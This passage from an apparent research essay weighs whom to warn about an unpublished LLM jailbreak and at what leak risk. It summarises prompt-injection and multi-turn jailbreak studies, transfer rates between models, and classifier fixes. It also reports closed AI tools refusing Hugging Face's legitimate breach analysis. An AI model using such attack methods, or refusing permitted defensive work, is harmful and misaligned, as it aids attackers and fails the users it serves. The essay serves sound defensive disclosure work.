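Many companies host models they didn't train, and some add their own filters. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) records a case in which the content filter on Microsoft's Azure cloud stopped a request to OpenAI's o4-mini before the model generated anything. In *Code as a Weapon* (2026), a provider hosting OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b rejected 123 prompts before they reached the model. Google's cloud adds its own filter to the Claude models it hosts, separate from Anthropic's, but according to *Beyond Training*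 (2026) it checks only images, for child sexual abuse material, so it would not affect a text jailbreak.

A jailbreak that fails on a model at one host may still work on the same model at another, because the first host's filter may have stopped it. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) counted 29 companies offering models over the internet in late 2025, mostly from the perspective of the Chinese market, and 24 of them offered at least one DeepSeek model. They list safety filters among the things that can differ between hosts, but didn't measure them.

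The researcher can often tell whether a vendor's filter or the model itself stopped an attempt. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each return a recognizable signal when a filter ends a run, so *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a safety test for AI agents in companies, counts those runs separately. Removing them didn't change any model's safety rank. It would matter more for a list of whom to warn, because a filter's block doesn't show whether the model itself would have refused.

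A researcher can find out whether an open-weight model is affected by running it on their own computer. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) does this to rule out a vendor's filter as the cause of a refusal. If the jailbreak works there, every host that relies only on the model's refusal training is also affected.

### How well one model predicts another

Testing every model is impractical, so it helps to know how well a result on one model predicts results on the others. A large 2026 study concerns indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, file or web page that an AI agent reads. In a chat jailbreak the attacker is the user, so the study's numbers may not apply exactly.

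Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a contest in which 464 people attacked 13 models 272,000 times, and 8,648 of the attacks succeeded. The researchers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others.

| Model the attacks had originally broken | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
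| Claude Opus 4.5 (44 attacks) | Not a transfer | 44–81% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 1–5% | Over 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks that broke the best-defended model worked on many others, while attacks that broke a weak model mostly worked on other weak ones. The same pattern appeared in the 2025 contest. Participants could adapt a successful attack from one model to another, which probably inflates the measured transfer rates. Chance lowers them, since many attacks failed even when the team reran them on the model they had originally broken.

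A jailbreak found on a weak model can also break a strong one. *JailBound* reports that prompts developed on a mid-sized Qwen model worked 17.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5, 32.9% on GPT-5.1 and 47.5% on Gemini 3 Pro. These rates aren't directly comparable with results from tests that used different tasks and grading.

Dziemian and colleagues used their transfer results to decide what to publish, releasing 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen but on none of the commercial models with private weights. If they ran each attack once per model, as their totals suggest, a single failure is weak evidence that an attack doesn't work on a model. Publishing the attacks also did nothing to protect companies that run Qwen.

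Models from the same company can also differ a lot. In the reruns, the attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. Li and colleagues found that customers kept using older open-weight models after newer versions came out, so a researcher who tests only the latest version can miss a vulnerable older model that is still widely used.

Chang and colleagues called a prompt reliable on one of their 150 small models if it worked at least nine times in ten. A prompt that was reliable on one model was also reliable on a second 75.0% of the time if the two came from the same pretraining run, 60.9% if they shared only training data, and 58.7% if they shared neither. Many of the prompts that weren't reliable on the second model must have come close, because the strongest tenth of prompts on one model succeeded on the second at 99% of their original rate when the models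 shared a run, and at 92% when they shared neither the run nor the data. All of these models had the same safety training, so 58.7% is probably too high for models from separate companies.

### Companies outside the usual panel

Researchers usually notify only the companies whose models they tested, so a company whose models nobody tests doesn't hear about the jailbreak. The test panels are similar: the CERT/CC note, the poetry study and the two contests all included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. Amazon was in both contests but not in the note or the study, and Cohere was in only one contest. None of the four included the Chinese developers Z.ai or MiniMax, although Li and colleagues report that several hosts offer their open-weight models.

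Testing the well-known models makes some sense because they have the most users. But less popular models may be more vulnerable, since a smaller developer may have spent less on safeguards. Attacks from the 2025 contest also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini, which weren't included in the contest.

Researchers can easily overlook companies that host a model someone else developed. At least two dozen services offer DeepSeek models, so a researcher who tests only DeepSeek's own service has covered one of them. Unit 42 didn't name the 17 products it tested, to avoid creating a false impression of particular companies, so readers can't tell from its results who else to warn.

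### What testing gives away

Every attempt on a live service sends the prompt to the company that runs it, before that company has agreed to keep it secret. Staff may see the prompt if monitoring flags the conversation, and if the service runs another developer's model, that developer may see it too. Testing can also breach the company's usage policy, and the company can close the researcher's account if it notices. Establishing that a model probably resists the jailbreak makes this worse, because it takes hundreds of attempts, which look a lot like an attack.

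A sensible order is to start with open-weight models on the researcher's own machine, where no company sees the prompt, and then move on to services whose owners invite this kind of testing, as Anthropic does through its program for cyber jailbreaks. On each service, the researcher can stop once a person has confirmed one success, so the most vulnerable services receive the fewest attempts. If a company doesn't invite such testing, the researcher can ask for permission without sending the prompt, or leave its models untested.

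Contests avoid much of the problem by getting the labs' agreement first. OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta helped design the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran. Partner labs then received the attacks on their own models and on open-weight models, while the British and American government AI institutes received all the attacks. A contest only works for labs that join, and it takes far longer than a researcher with a dangerous jailbreak may want to wait.

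### When to assume that an untested company is affected

Shared weights are the strongest reason to assume that a company is affected without testing its service. If the jailbreak works on an open-weight model on the researcher's own machine, the researcher should treat every company that serves that model as affected unless a test shows that the company's filter reliably stops the attack.

The same goes for companies that have fine-tuned the model, meaning trained it further for their own purposes. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) compared eight open models with five fine-tuned versions of each, and found that jailbreaks developed on the base model carried over to its fine-tuned versions much better than jailbreaks developed on unrelated models. Fine-tuning for a harmless task such as math or coding evidently doesn't remove the weakness.

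Companies don't always reveal which model they started from. Chang and colleagues measured how often 50 random jailbreak prompts worked on a model, and from this they could identify its pretraining run among 75 candidates 98% of the time. But they tested the method only on models with the same type of safety training, and using it on a live service would mean sending hundreds of jailbreak attempts.

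Shared training is weaker evidence that a jailbreak will carry over. Given Angell and colleagues' results on imitation, a model known to have been trained on another model's answers should be among the first the researcher tests. If testing isn't possible, warning the company is reasonable when the jailbreak works reliably on the model that was imitated. Similar training data alone isn't a good reason to warn a company, since in Chang and colleagues' experiment it raised the chance that a reliable prompt would work on another model by only about two percentage points.

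When a company's models have nothing known in common with the affected ones, the best guide is which models the jailbreak broke. If it broke the best-defended ones, the researcher should presume that an untested model is affected too. If it broke only weakly defended models, others like them are likely to be affected, but the result is weak evidence about well-defended ones. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes checking whether failures found on OpenAI's small open-weight model predict failures in Claude, Gemini and others. Until someone has measured this well, a well-defended model that nobody has tried should stay on the list as untested, and its developer should at least get an offer to test it.

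## What can each kind of recipient do with a warning?

A company can protect people from a jailbreak only through what it controls. It may be able to retrain the model, filter the requests and answers that pass through its servers, or watch and close customers' accounts. A frontier lab can do all of these for its own service. A website that stores models for download can do none of them once someone has a copy. A warning may therefore be of little use to some affected companies but very useful to a company that trained no model and can still filter traffic or close accounts.

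### Frontier labs

A lab that receives a working example of a jailbreak can block that exact prompt almost immediately. It can then train a safety classifier to recognize similar prompts, as Anthropic did after Amazon reported a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5. How much this helps depends on how many examples the classifier needs to catch a whole family of attacks. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) measured this in an experiment that Anthropic helped to fund.

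The researchers used six known kinds of jailbreak and three models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and two small open-weight models from Meta and Mistral. They put Llama Guard 2, an open classifier from Meta that checks incoming requests, in front of each model. To simulate a warning, they gave the defenders one successful example of each kind of jailbreak. Another language model wrote up to 1,000 imitations of each example, aimed at other harmful requests, and the researchers retrained the classifier on these imitations and harmless requests from real users.

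Attack success fell by 99.6% for new attacks of the same kind and by 93.6% for altered versions that the defenders hadn't seen, which represented attackers adapting to the fix. Much of the reduction came from the imitations. When the team retrained the classifier on the original examples alone, 12% of attacks still succeeded on average, compared with about 1.3% when it used the full set of imitations.

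The team also tried a cruder defense, in which a language model saw one example of each kind of attack and wrote text patterns to block. This cut attacks of the same kind more than fifteenfold, but it lost much more of its effect on the altered versions. A lab that only blocks patterns is less protected once attackers change their wording.

The percentages are relative to the success rate before the fix, so they don't mean that nearly every attack fails. If a jailbreak worked half the time before the fix, an altered version would work about 3% of the time afterwards, and an attacker would need roughly 30 tries per success instead of two. Thirty suspicious requests from one account are also much easier for the lab's monitoring to notice. But an attacker who finds a version that reliably gets past the fix can keep using it until the lab learns of it.

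Nobody in this experiment attacked the retrained classifier and adapted to its responses. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who learn how such a defense works may design around it, and that future techniques may be harder to block. They also expect quick responses to work best when each failure does little harm, since the lab then has time to learn from misuse. A single complete answer about a biological weapon could do lasting damage, so a lab can't safely wait for that kind of misuse to show up in its records, and a researcher's warning may be its only early example.

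### What a stricter classifier costs

All five defenses that Peng and colleagues compared made the system refuse more harmless requests. The increase was minimal for the retrained classifier, partly because the team had set the classifier's threshold to keep the original refusal rate.

That result is probably too favorable. The harmless requests came from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, after automatic tools had filtered out inappropriate content. They therefore probably include few of the medical and security questions that a stricter classifier is most likely to reject. The team also trained the classifier on requests from WildChat, which they acknowledge may explain part of the good result.

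A service handling ten million exchanges a day would refuse 5,000 of them at the 0.05% refusal rate that Anthropic reports for its two-stage system. If a new jailbreak brings in only a handful of attackers a day, even a small increase in the refusal rate would affect many more ordinary users than attackers.

Refusals can also hurt defenders. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* describes an intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Closed AI tools blocked the company's analysis of the break-in because they couldn't tell defenders from attackers. Hugging Face instead ran an open-weight model, GLM 5.2, on its own servers to go through more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. Nvidia, a chip maker that publishes open models, was arguing for them in this post, so it had a reason to pick the example. Still, a lab that tightens its cyber classifier after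 a warning risks more cases like this.

### Searching the records and retraining the model

With a working example, a lab can also search the conversations it has kept for the same pattern and close the accounts behind any matches. The researcher can't do this, and the result helps determine how long the embargo should last. If attackers are already using the jailbreak, a long embargo mainly keeps other affected companies from learning about it. If the search finds nothing, secrecy is probably still protecting people.

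Retraining the model takes longer, because the lab has to check that the new version hasn't become worse at other things. But the improvement then applies everywhere the new version runs, including services with no classifier. A lab that receives a warning will probably update the classifier first and leave retraining for the next release.

### Can a lab really fix a jailbreak quickly?

If Google is right that jailbreaks take long-term work to fix, warning a lab achieves little within a normal embargo. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, however, think companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn about it.

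The disagreement is largely about what "fix" means. The classifier experiment supports Barton-Cooper and Gleave on filters, since one example of each kind was enough to stop most related attacks. But it offers no evidence that the underlying model became safer, and without the classifier the jailbreak would work as before.

Peng and colleagues share Google's starting point. They note that no defense has proved completely robust and that people have publicly broken some of the strongest within hours of release. They conclude that labs should get better at detecting and blocking new attacks quickly. On that view, reports are more valuable when a permanent solution is far off, because each one lets the company block an attack that people could use now.

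The Ben-Gurion team found that a known jailbreak still worked on many chatbots after seven months. This doesn't clearly favor Google, because companies may have been unable to fix the problem or may not have tried.

The number of possible jailbreaks gives Google a better argument. Peng and colleagues trained one classifier against six kinds with little increase in refusals, but attackers can combine far more techniques, and nobody knows how refusals would grow as a lab adds more kinds. A classifier that judges each message separately may also have trouble detecting attacks that spread a harmful request over many innocent-looking messages.

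A warning is still worth giving if the lab can block the jailbreak by the day of publication, when most attackers will learn about it. The lab may have to block a new variant a month later, which is a reason to keep the reporting channel open.

A lab's response protects only the people using its own service. The lab can't update open-weight models it has already released or add a classifier to a competitor's product. The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement covers its member firms, though Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask for public information on how much those firms use it. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* points out that a report to one developer generally does nothing to speed up reporting to another. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) calls for a central organization to sort reports and pass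 them to everyone affected. Without one, the researcher has to contact the smaller companies too.

### Smaller API providers

Some smaller API providers train their own models, as Mistral and Cohere do. They have the same remedies as a frontier lab but fewer people to apply them. Others resell access to another company's model. A reseller can check requests before passing them on, check answers before returning them, and close a customer's account, but it can't retrain the model.

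The classifier experiment suggests that a reseller's filter could work well. Like a reseller, the team couldn't change GPT-4o's parameters, and it protected the model by checking requests before they reached it. It used models that anyone can download, the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 2 and Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which wrote the imitations. A small provider could probably afford to run both.

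Companies have since released more tools of this kind. Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* lists several:

- Shieldstral, a safety classifier from Mistral whose parameters anyone can download and use.
- NeMo Guardrails, Nvidia's software for enforcing safety policies on an AI system.
- Garak, Nvidia's scanner, which checks a model for jailbreaks, data leaks and hidden instructions before release.
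- RAMPART, a Microsoft tool that turns attacks found in testing into tests that run again whenever the software changes.

A provider that installs one of these tools still needs a warning. A scanner can try only the attacks someone has put into it, so it would miss an unpublished jailbreak unless the new attack resembles an old one. An off-the-shelf classifier can also miss new attacks. Llama Guard 2 was already checking requests in the experiment, and the team retrained it because some attacks got through. The provider needs a working example of the jailbreak, which it can then use with a tool like RAMPART to check that the next version of its product still blocks the attack. It also has to store that test safely, since the test contains the attack.

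A small provider may find false refusals easier to manage in one respect. A company that sells a writing assistant can be strict about chemistry with little inconvenience to its customers, and it can use its own ordinary traffic to set the classifier's threshold. A general chatbot has to serve chemists and novelists with the same settings. But a small provider also sees fewer requests, so it will be slower to notice when a new filter starts refusing legitimate ones.

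It is much less certain that a smaller provider has anyone to do this work. Peng and colleagues say that a quick response requires established procedures and an efficient way to test and deploy changes. There is little public evidence on how many smaller providers have these, or even someone whose job includes reading jailbreak reports. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, even experienced researchers often don't know where to report a flaw, partly because developers keep several inboxes for different kinds of reports. SpaceXAI, which is far bigger than most resellers, answered Barton-Cooper's report with an automatic reply.

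A warning to a small provider is therefore more useful if it comes with a remedy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organization to help labs share fixes, for instance by securely hosting data for training classifiers. The same organization could give small providers a finished classifier, which they could install without seeing the original prompt. This would mean less work for a company with no safety team, and fewer people would see the jailbreak. However, no one has tested how well such a classifier would work on a provider's own traffic or how much an attacker could learn by probing it.

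A reseller's filter protects only that reseller's customers. The same model stays vulnerable on every other service that offers it, and the company that trained it may not know of the problem. If a reseller gets a warning, the model's developer should usually get one too.

### Developers of open-weight models

An open-weight developer can train its next release to resist a reported jailbreak and publish a filter for people who run the current one. It can't change copies that people have already downloaded or see how they use them.

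A study by the networking company Cisco, *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), tested how much protection those copies have on their own, using eight open-weight models. (This is a different Chang from the one who compared 150 small models.) The researchers sent each model 1,024 single prompts. They then had another AI model attack it in longer conversations, building up to the harmful request with one of five approaches. A separate language model judged whether each attack had worked. Success could mean a harmful answer or something like revealing private instructions.

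| Model | Single prompt | Longer conversation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | 22.0% | 92.8% | 4.2 |
| Meta Llama 3.3-70B | 16.7% | 87.0% | 5.2 |
| Alibaba Qwen3-32B | 12.7% | 86.2% | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.1% | 79.7% | 4.4 |
| Microsoft Phi-4 | 6.4% | 54.2% | 8.5 |
| Zhipu AI GLM-4.5-Air | 7.4% | 48.4% | 6.5 |
| OpenAI gpt-oss-20b | 6.4% | 39.7% | 6.2 |
| Google Gemma-3-1B | 15.3% | 25.9% | 1.7 |

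On average, attacks succeeded 13.1% of the time with a single prompt and 64.2% in a longer conversation. The paper describes this as a two- to tenfold increase, but the increases in its figures range from 1.7-fold to 8.5-fold.

Part of the increase may come from having more chances. Seven independent attempts that each work 13.1% of the time would succeed at least once in about 63% of cases. This doesn't explain the whole difference, because real attempts on one model aren't independent and an attacker in a conversation can also react to each answer. Still, comparing one prompt with a whole conversation isn't quite a like-for-like test.

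The paper attributes the differences between models to how much their developers prioritized safety. It cites Meta's statement that developers who build on Llama are "in the driver seat" on safety, and Mistral's acknowledgement that Large-2 has no moderation mechanisms. Size is another possible explanation, at least for Google's result. Gemma-3-1B has about a billion parameters, compared with 70 billion for the Llama model, and a model that small may lose track of a long conversation before it produces anything harmful.

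Cisco also sells AI security products. It used one to run the tests and recommends products of this kind in the paper. According to the paper, the automated judge may have made errors in both directions, and repeating the tests may give different results. The gap between 26% and 93% is probably too large for judging errors to explain, but a difference of a few points between two models means little.

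*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a later Cisco paper, reports a similar comparison of closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), attacks in longer conversations succeeded between 7.9% and 88.3% of the time on 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. The most vulnerable closed model was about as easy to break as the second most vulnerable open one, so open and closed models differ less in vulnerability than one might expect. But the company that runs a closed model can quickly put a new classifier in front of it, while anyone who downloaded Mistral Large-2 has to add one themselves.

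### Is it pointless to warn an open-weight developer?

The strongest argument for leaving these developers off the list is that anyone with a downloaded copy of the model can remove its safeguards, so the developer's fix doesn't stop them. Telling the developer also adds one more party that might leak the jailbreak.

The argument holds for attackers who have a copy of the model, the skill to alter it and a computer powerful enough to run it. It doesn't cover someone who reaches the model only through another company's product. If a bank uses an open-weight model for its customer service chatbot, a stranger typing into the chat window can't change the model's parameters. A jailbreak may be the only way that person can make the chatbot misbehave, and a filter in front of it would protect the bank. Large models also need expensive hardware, so many attackers will use a hosted copy and face the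 same restriction.

Developers of open-weight models often run a hosted service as well. DeepSeek and Mistral do, and they can respond on their own servers as any API provider would. OpenAI and Google release open-weight models alongside their commercial ones, so one report may help them protect both.

A warning can also improve models that don't exist yet. Fine-tuned versions tend to share the weaknesses of their base model, so if the developer makes its next base model more resistant, the people who fine-tune it may start from a safer point. Chang, Conley and colleagues note that fine-tuning can strengthen a model against jailbreaks as well as strip its protections, so this isn't automatic. Some developers may also do nothing. The same paper reports that Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't acknowledge safety or security in the technical reports on the models it tested, whereas Google,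 OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft described steps against malicious fine-tuning. (How to approach the Chinese developers among them is a separate question.)

The benefit is limited because, during the embargo, the developer can't tell the thousands of companies that run its model without effectively publishing the jailbreak. It can only prepare a filter and a notice to release on the day the jailbreak becomes public. Everyone who runs the model then has to install the filter while attackers are already reading the paper. If the developer hadn't been warned, though, those companies would have neither a filter nor a notice that day.

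How much a warning adds also depends on how weak the model already is. Ordinary conversation attacks succeeded against Mistral Large-2 in 93% of Cisco's tests, so keeping one more jailbreak secret protects almost nobody. The developer's most useful response would be a general filter, which it could build without knowing the new jailbreak. A new jailbreak helps attackers more against a model like gpt-oss-20b, which resisted most of the attacks, and its developer has more to protect.

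Warning the developer of an open-weight model is worthwhile when many companies build products on the model, when the developer also runs it as a service, or when its safeguards still stop most known attacks. If the main danger is that the model will explain how to make a weapon to someone running their own copy, a warning to the developer does very little to reduce that danger for the current release.

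### Hosting platforms

A hosting platform can filter requests to a model only if it runs the model for its customers. Platforms that only store models for people to download don't see the requests.

Amazon, Microsoft and the smaller company Fireworks AI host other developers' models. A host can put one classifier in front of many models, including those whose developers never answered the researcher. Microsoft already runs such a filter on Azure. A host can also close accounts and replace an old model with a newer version, which the developer of an open-weight model can't do for copies it doesn't run. Since customers tend to keep using older models, a host's response could protect more people than the developer's next release.

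But a host's filter covers only its own service, so reaching every service that offers DeepSeek's models would take about two dozen warnings. A host also knows the model less well than its developer does, so it may have to use a less precise filter. Its customers may include security companies that rent a model because it answers questions other services refuse.

A download store can do much less. It can put a notice on the model's page, link to a filter or a newer version, or remove the model. None of these steps affects copies people already have, and removing a popular model during the embargo would alert attentive attackers that something is wrong with it. The notice is mainly useful on publication day, when it can reach people who are about to download the model. The store could also put the notice on fine-tuned versions whose uploaders state which model they started from.

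Hugging Face is the most important store for this purpose. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, says more than 18 million developers, researchers and creators use it to share over 3 million models, and more than 200,000 companies use it to find, adapt and deploy AI. Companies can download a model from Hugging Face or deploy it through the site, choosing which outside service runs it. A researcher may therefore have to warn Hugging Face about the model's page and a different company about the running copy.

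Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, which announced on 3 September 2026 that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports that the US Justice Department has asked whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI. Huang promises that Hugging Face will stay open to every model builder.

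If the deal between Nvidia and Hugging Face goes through, a warning to Hugging Face will also be a warning to Nvidia, which publishes its own open models and has backed both OpenAI and Anthropic. Nvidia has far more engineers, which could speed up a response, but it could also learn early about weaknesses in models that compete with its own. Before sending the details, a researcher could reasonably ask who at the merged company would see the report.

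### Does Nvidia's alliance accept jailbreak reports?

A single channel for warning many hosts would help, and the Open Secure AI Alliance looks suited to running one. Nvidia founded the alliance with other companies in 2026, and it had more than 120 member organizations by August. Nvidia's founding announcement lists Amazon, Microsoft, Fireworks AI and Hugging Face among its partners, along with model developers such as Mistral, Cohere and SpaceXAI. It doesn't list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, so the alliance's reach is strongest among hosts and open-weight developers.

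The alliance doesn't yet offer a working channel for jailbreak reports. The closest thing is a draft proposal called the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) published it for comment on 4 August. Under the draft, organizations would confidentially report AI security incidents and near misses, SAFE would notify other affected organizations, and a neutral body would turn recurring failures into recommendations. On its website, the alliance invites comments on the draft but gives no address for reporting a flaw.

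Even if the members adopt SAFE, it may not suit a new jailbreak. The proposal is about organizations learning from failures in their own systems, and an outside researcher's successful test may not count as a near miss. Members would also have to share information within set times, such as 72 hours for notifying customers, according to Cybersecurity Dive. That deadline makes sense after a break-in, when customers need to protect themselves, but it could end the embargo on a secret jailbreak within three days, before other companies had a filter ready.

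Companies might also hold back because SAFE has no formal legal protection for those who voluntarily disclose damaging details, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), although an Nvidia security executive told Axios there had been very little pushback. For now, a researcher who wants to warn several hosts has to write to each one or ask CERT/CC to do it.

The table compares what the four kinds of recipient can do, with a separate row for each kind of host. The speeds are rough estimates because companies rarely publish how long a fix took.

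| Recipient | What it can change | How fast | Whom it protects | What it can't reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab | Classifiers, accounts and the model itself | Probably days for a classifier, much longer for the model | Everyone using its own service | Its released open-weight models, other labs' services |
| Smaller API provider | Filters and accounts, plus the model if it trained it | Days with the right staff, otherwise unclear | Its own customers | The weakness in a resold model, the same model elsewhere |
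| Open-weight developer | The next release, a published filter, its own hosted service | Probably days for a filter, months for a release | Companies that install the fix, users of its own service | Copies people have already downloaded |
| Host that runs models | Filters for every model it runs, accounts, which versions it offers | Probably days | Customers of all the models it runs | Downloaded copies, other hosts |
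| Download store | Notices, links to fixes, removal of a model | Almost immediately | People who visit the model's page afterwards | Requests to any downloaded copy |

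## How much does each added recipient raise the risk of a leak?

Even if each recipient adds only a little risk, a long list can make a leak likely. If each of n recipients independently has probability p of leaking the jailbreak during the embargo, the chance that none of them leaks it is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is 2%, the chance of a leak is 18% with ten recipients and 55% with forty.

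The true value of p for jailbreaks is unknown. CERT/CC's *Maintaining Pre-Disclosure Secrecy* uses one in 1,000 as an example, which is twenty times lower than 2%. The choice makes a large difference:

| Number of recipients | Chance of a leak at 0.1% each | Chance of a leak at 2% each |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (CERT/CC's jailbreak warning, 2025) | 0.7% | 13% |
| 10 | 1% | 18% |
| 40 | 4% | 55% |
| 150 (a flaw in the internet's address system, 2008) | 14% | 95% |
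| 1,643 (the Log4j software flaws, 2021) | 81% | Almost 100% |

Under the formula, each recipient adds about p to the risk at first, and the total levels off as it approaches 100%. This differs from CERT/CC's description, which says the risk grows exponentially with the number of parties.

Telling one company can mean telling many people. CERT/CC notes that even a case with few vendors can quickly involve hundreds of people. If each person who sees the jailbreak has a 0.01% chance of leaking it, p is about 2% for a company that shows it to 200 people and about 0.1% for one that shows it to ten. The same company could therefore fall in either column of the table, depending on how many people can open the report.

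Linux developers have argued about this in a discussion of linux-distros, a private mailing list that warns makers of Linux distributions (packaged versions of the operating system) about flaws before publication. One participant said that an embargoed flaw might as well be public if it is in a bug tracker open to a whole company. Solar Designer (2017), who set up the list, thought that was an exaggeration but agreed that such wide access would break the list's policy.

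### Why leaks aren't independent

Recipients often share a mailing list or a coordinator, and a break-in there would expose everyone's copy at once. Because of shared causes like this, the formula gives too high a risk for long lists. If such a break-in were the only way anything could leak, forty recipients would be no riskier than one.

Once part of the secret is circulating as a rumor, people who had kept quiet may see little harm in confirming it, so one leak makes another more likely. This affects how complete the leaked information becomes more than it affects the chance of a first leak.

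Recipients also differ in how likely they are to leak. Nine careful companies with a 1% risk each and one careless company with a 30% risk give a 36% chance of a leak, about twice the chance with ten companies at 2% each. CERT/CC warns that a broader audience is more likely to include parties who aren't used to embargoes or have other priorities. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing two possible lists than for predicting whether a particular jailbreak will leak.

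### When a warning is worth the risk

A researcher should add a recipient when s·f·H, the average harm a warning would prevent, is greater than p·L, the average harm it would cause. Here s is the recipient's share of the expected harm, f is the chance that a warning leads to a fix in time, and H is the harm if nobody is prepared at publication. p is the chance that the warning causes an early leak, and L is the added harm of that leak.

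The examples below use H = 100 and L = 60. These and the other numbers in the table are illustrative, not estimates. L is lower than H because some companies may already have a fix when the leak happens.

| Recipient and what it gets | s | f | p | Harm prevented | Expected leak cost | Add it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large lab, full prompt | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 24 | 1.2 | Yes |
| Small provider, full prompt | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 1.2 | No |
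| Small provider, summary | 0.005 | 0.3 | 0.002 | 0.15 | 0.12 | Barely |

The large lab would be worth telling even if it had a 39% chance of leaking. The small provider shouldn't get the full prompt, but a summary without the prompt is barely worth sending, because it cuts the leak risk by more than it cuts the chance of a fix. If the summary led to a fix 20% of the time instead of 30%, the warning would prevent only 0.10 of harm while adding 0.12.

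Dividing both sides by H gives s·f > p·(L/H), so L and H matter only through their ratio. A jailbreak ten times as dangerous, with H = 1,000 and L = 600, should go to the same recipients. Severity changes the answer only if it also changes s, f, p or L/H, for example if people would pay more for a more dangerous jailbreak and this raised p.

The rule slightly overstates the expected harm from leaks when the list is long. If each of forty recipients has a 2% chance of leaking, there is already a 55% chance that at least one will, so a forty-first adds about 0.9 percentage points instead of 2. The expected harm from adding that recipient falls to about 0.5, still twice the harm that a full warning to the small provider would prevent. The benefit of the warning falls too, since a leak may come before the provider has a fix.

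The result is the same when the small providers are treated as a group. Forty of them would together account for 20% of the harm. Sending them all the full prompt would prevent 10 units of harm but cause an expected 33 through leaks. Sending them all a summary would prevent 6 units and cause about 4.6.

### If attackers move to models that nobody fixed

Each company's share of the harm, treated as fixed so far, can rise when another company blocks the jailbreak, because users may take the same prompt to another service. Suppose the large lab, whose share is 0.3, fixes its model and 15% of its would-be misuse moves to one small provider. That adds 0.045 to the provider's share, raising it from 0.005 to 0.05.

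A warning with the full prompt prevents 2.5 of harm and adds 1.2 through the risk of a leak, so the provider now belongs on the list. The break-even share is 2.4% of the total harm. A summary would prevent 1.5 and add 0.12. Its net benefit is 1.38, compared with 1.3 for the full prompt, but that difference is too small to mean much with made-up inputs.

This reversal depends on the misuse concentrating at one provider. If it spread evenly over forty unfixed providers, each one's share would rise only to about 0.006, and the full prompt still wouldn't be worth sending to any of them. But concentration is plausible because many jailbreakers post their findings on X, and a post naming the one service where a prompt still works could drive the misuse there.

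Not every attacker would move to another provider. A small provider's own model may know too little to help someone build a weapon. Attackers are more likely to move to a company hosting a copy of the same open-weight model, since its answers would be much the same. We don't know how much misuse would move, and the 15% is an assumption. If it were right, the benefit of warning the large lab would fall from 24 to about 20, still far more than the expected harm from a leak.

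Whether to warn a company therefore depends on who else gets a warning. Warning only the largest labs may make the companies left out more attractive to attackers.

### The 2008 DNS flaw: 150 vendors and one security firm

A software case from 2008 provides a rough test of these numbers. Early that year Dan Kaminsky, a researcher at the security company IOActive, found a flaw in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates the names people type into the numerical addresses computers use (Schneier, *The DNS Vulnerability*). The flaw let attackers plant false addresses and send people to fake websites.

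*Responsible Disclosure* (Faber, 2008) describes how CERT coordinated the response to Kaminsky's DNS flaw. After DNS experts met at Microsoft on 31 March, CERT contacted roughly 150 vendors. Its first message asked only who had written their own DNS software, and a second gave the technical details and the timeline. The vendors released their patches together on 8 July, and Kaminsky planned to explain the flaw at a conference on 7 August, so that users would have 30 days to install them.

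Nothing leaked during the 14 weeks of coordination before the patches came out. If each of 150 vendors had a 2% chance of leaking, the chance of no leak would have been only about 5%. At 0.1% each, it would have been 86%. One success can't establish the leak rate, and some vendors may have received only the survey. Still, the result suggests that vendors with a stake in the fix can have leak rates well below 2%.

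The details leaked on 21 July, 13 days after the patches. Halvar Flake, a reverse engineering expert, posted a guess about the flaw, and a few hours later a researcher at Matasano Security who knew the details confirmed it on the company's blog, according to TechNewsWorld's *Researcher Spills Beans on DNS Flaw Specs*. Matasano removed the post and apologized, but others had already copied it. In a mailing list message that day, *Kaminsky's DNS Issue Leaked?*, natron (2008) wrote that Flake's guess was close but incomplete and that Matasano, which Kaminsky had briefed by phone, supplied the rest.

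Matasano kept quiet until an outsider came close to the answer, which shows how a rumor can undermine the independence assumption. Under the rule, Matasano also should not have been told, at least on these grounds, because a security firm with no DNS software to fix has a share of the harm close to zero. Any leak risk is then too much, unless the firm helps others fix the problem.

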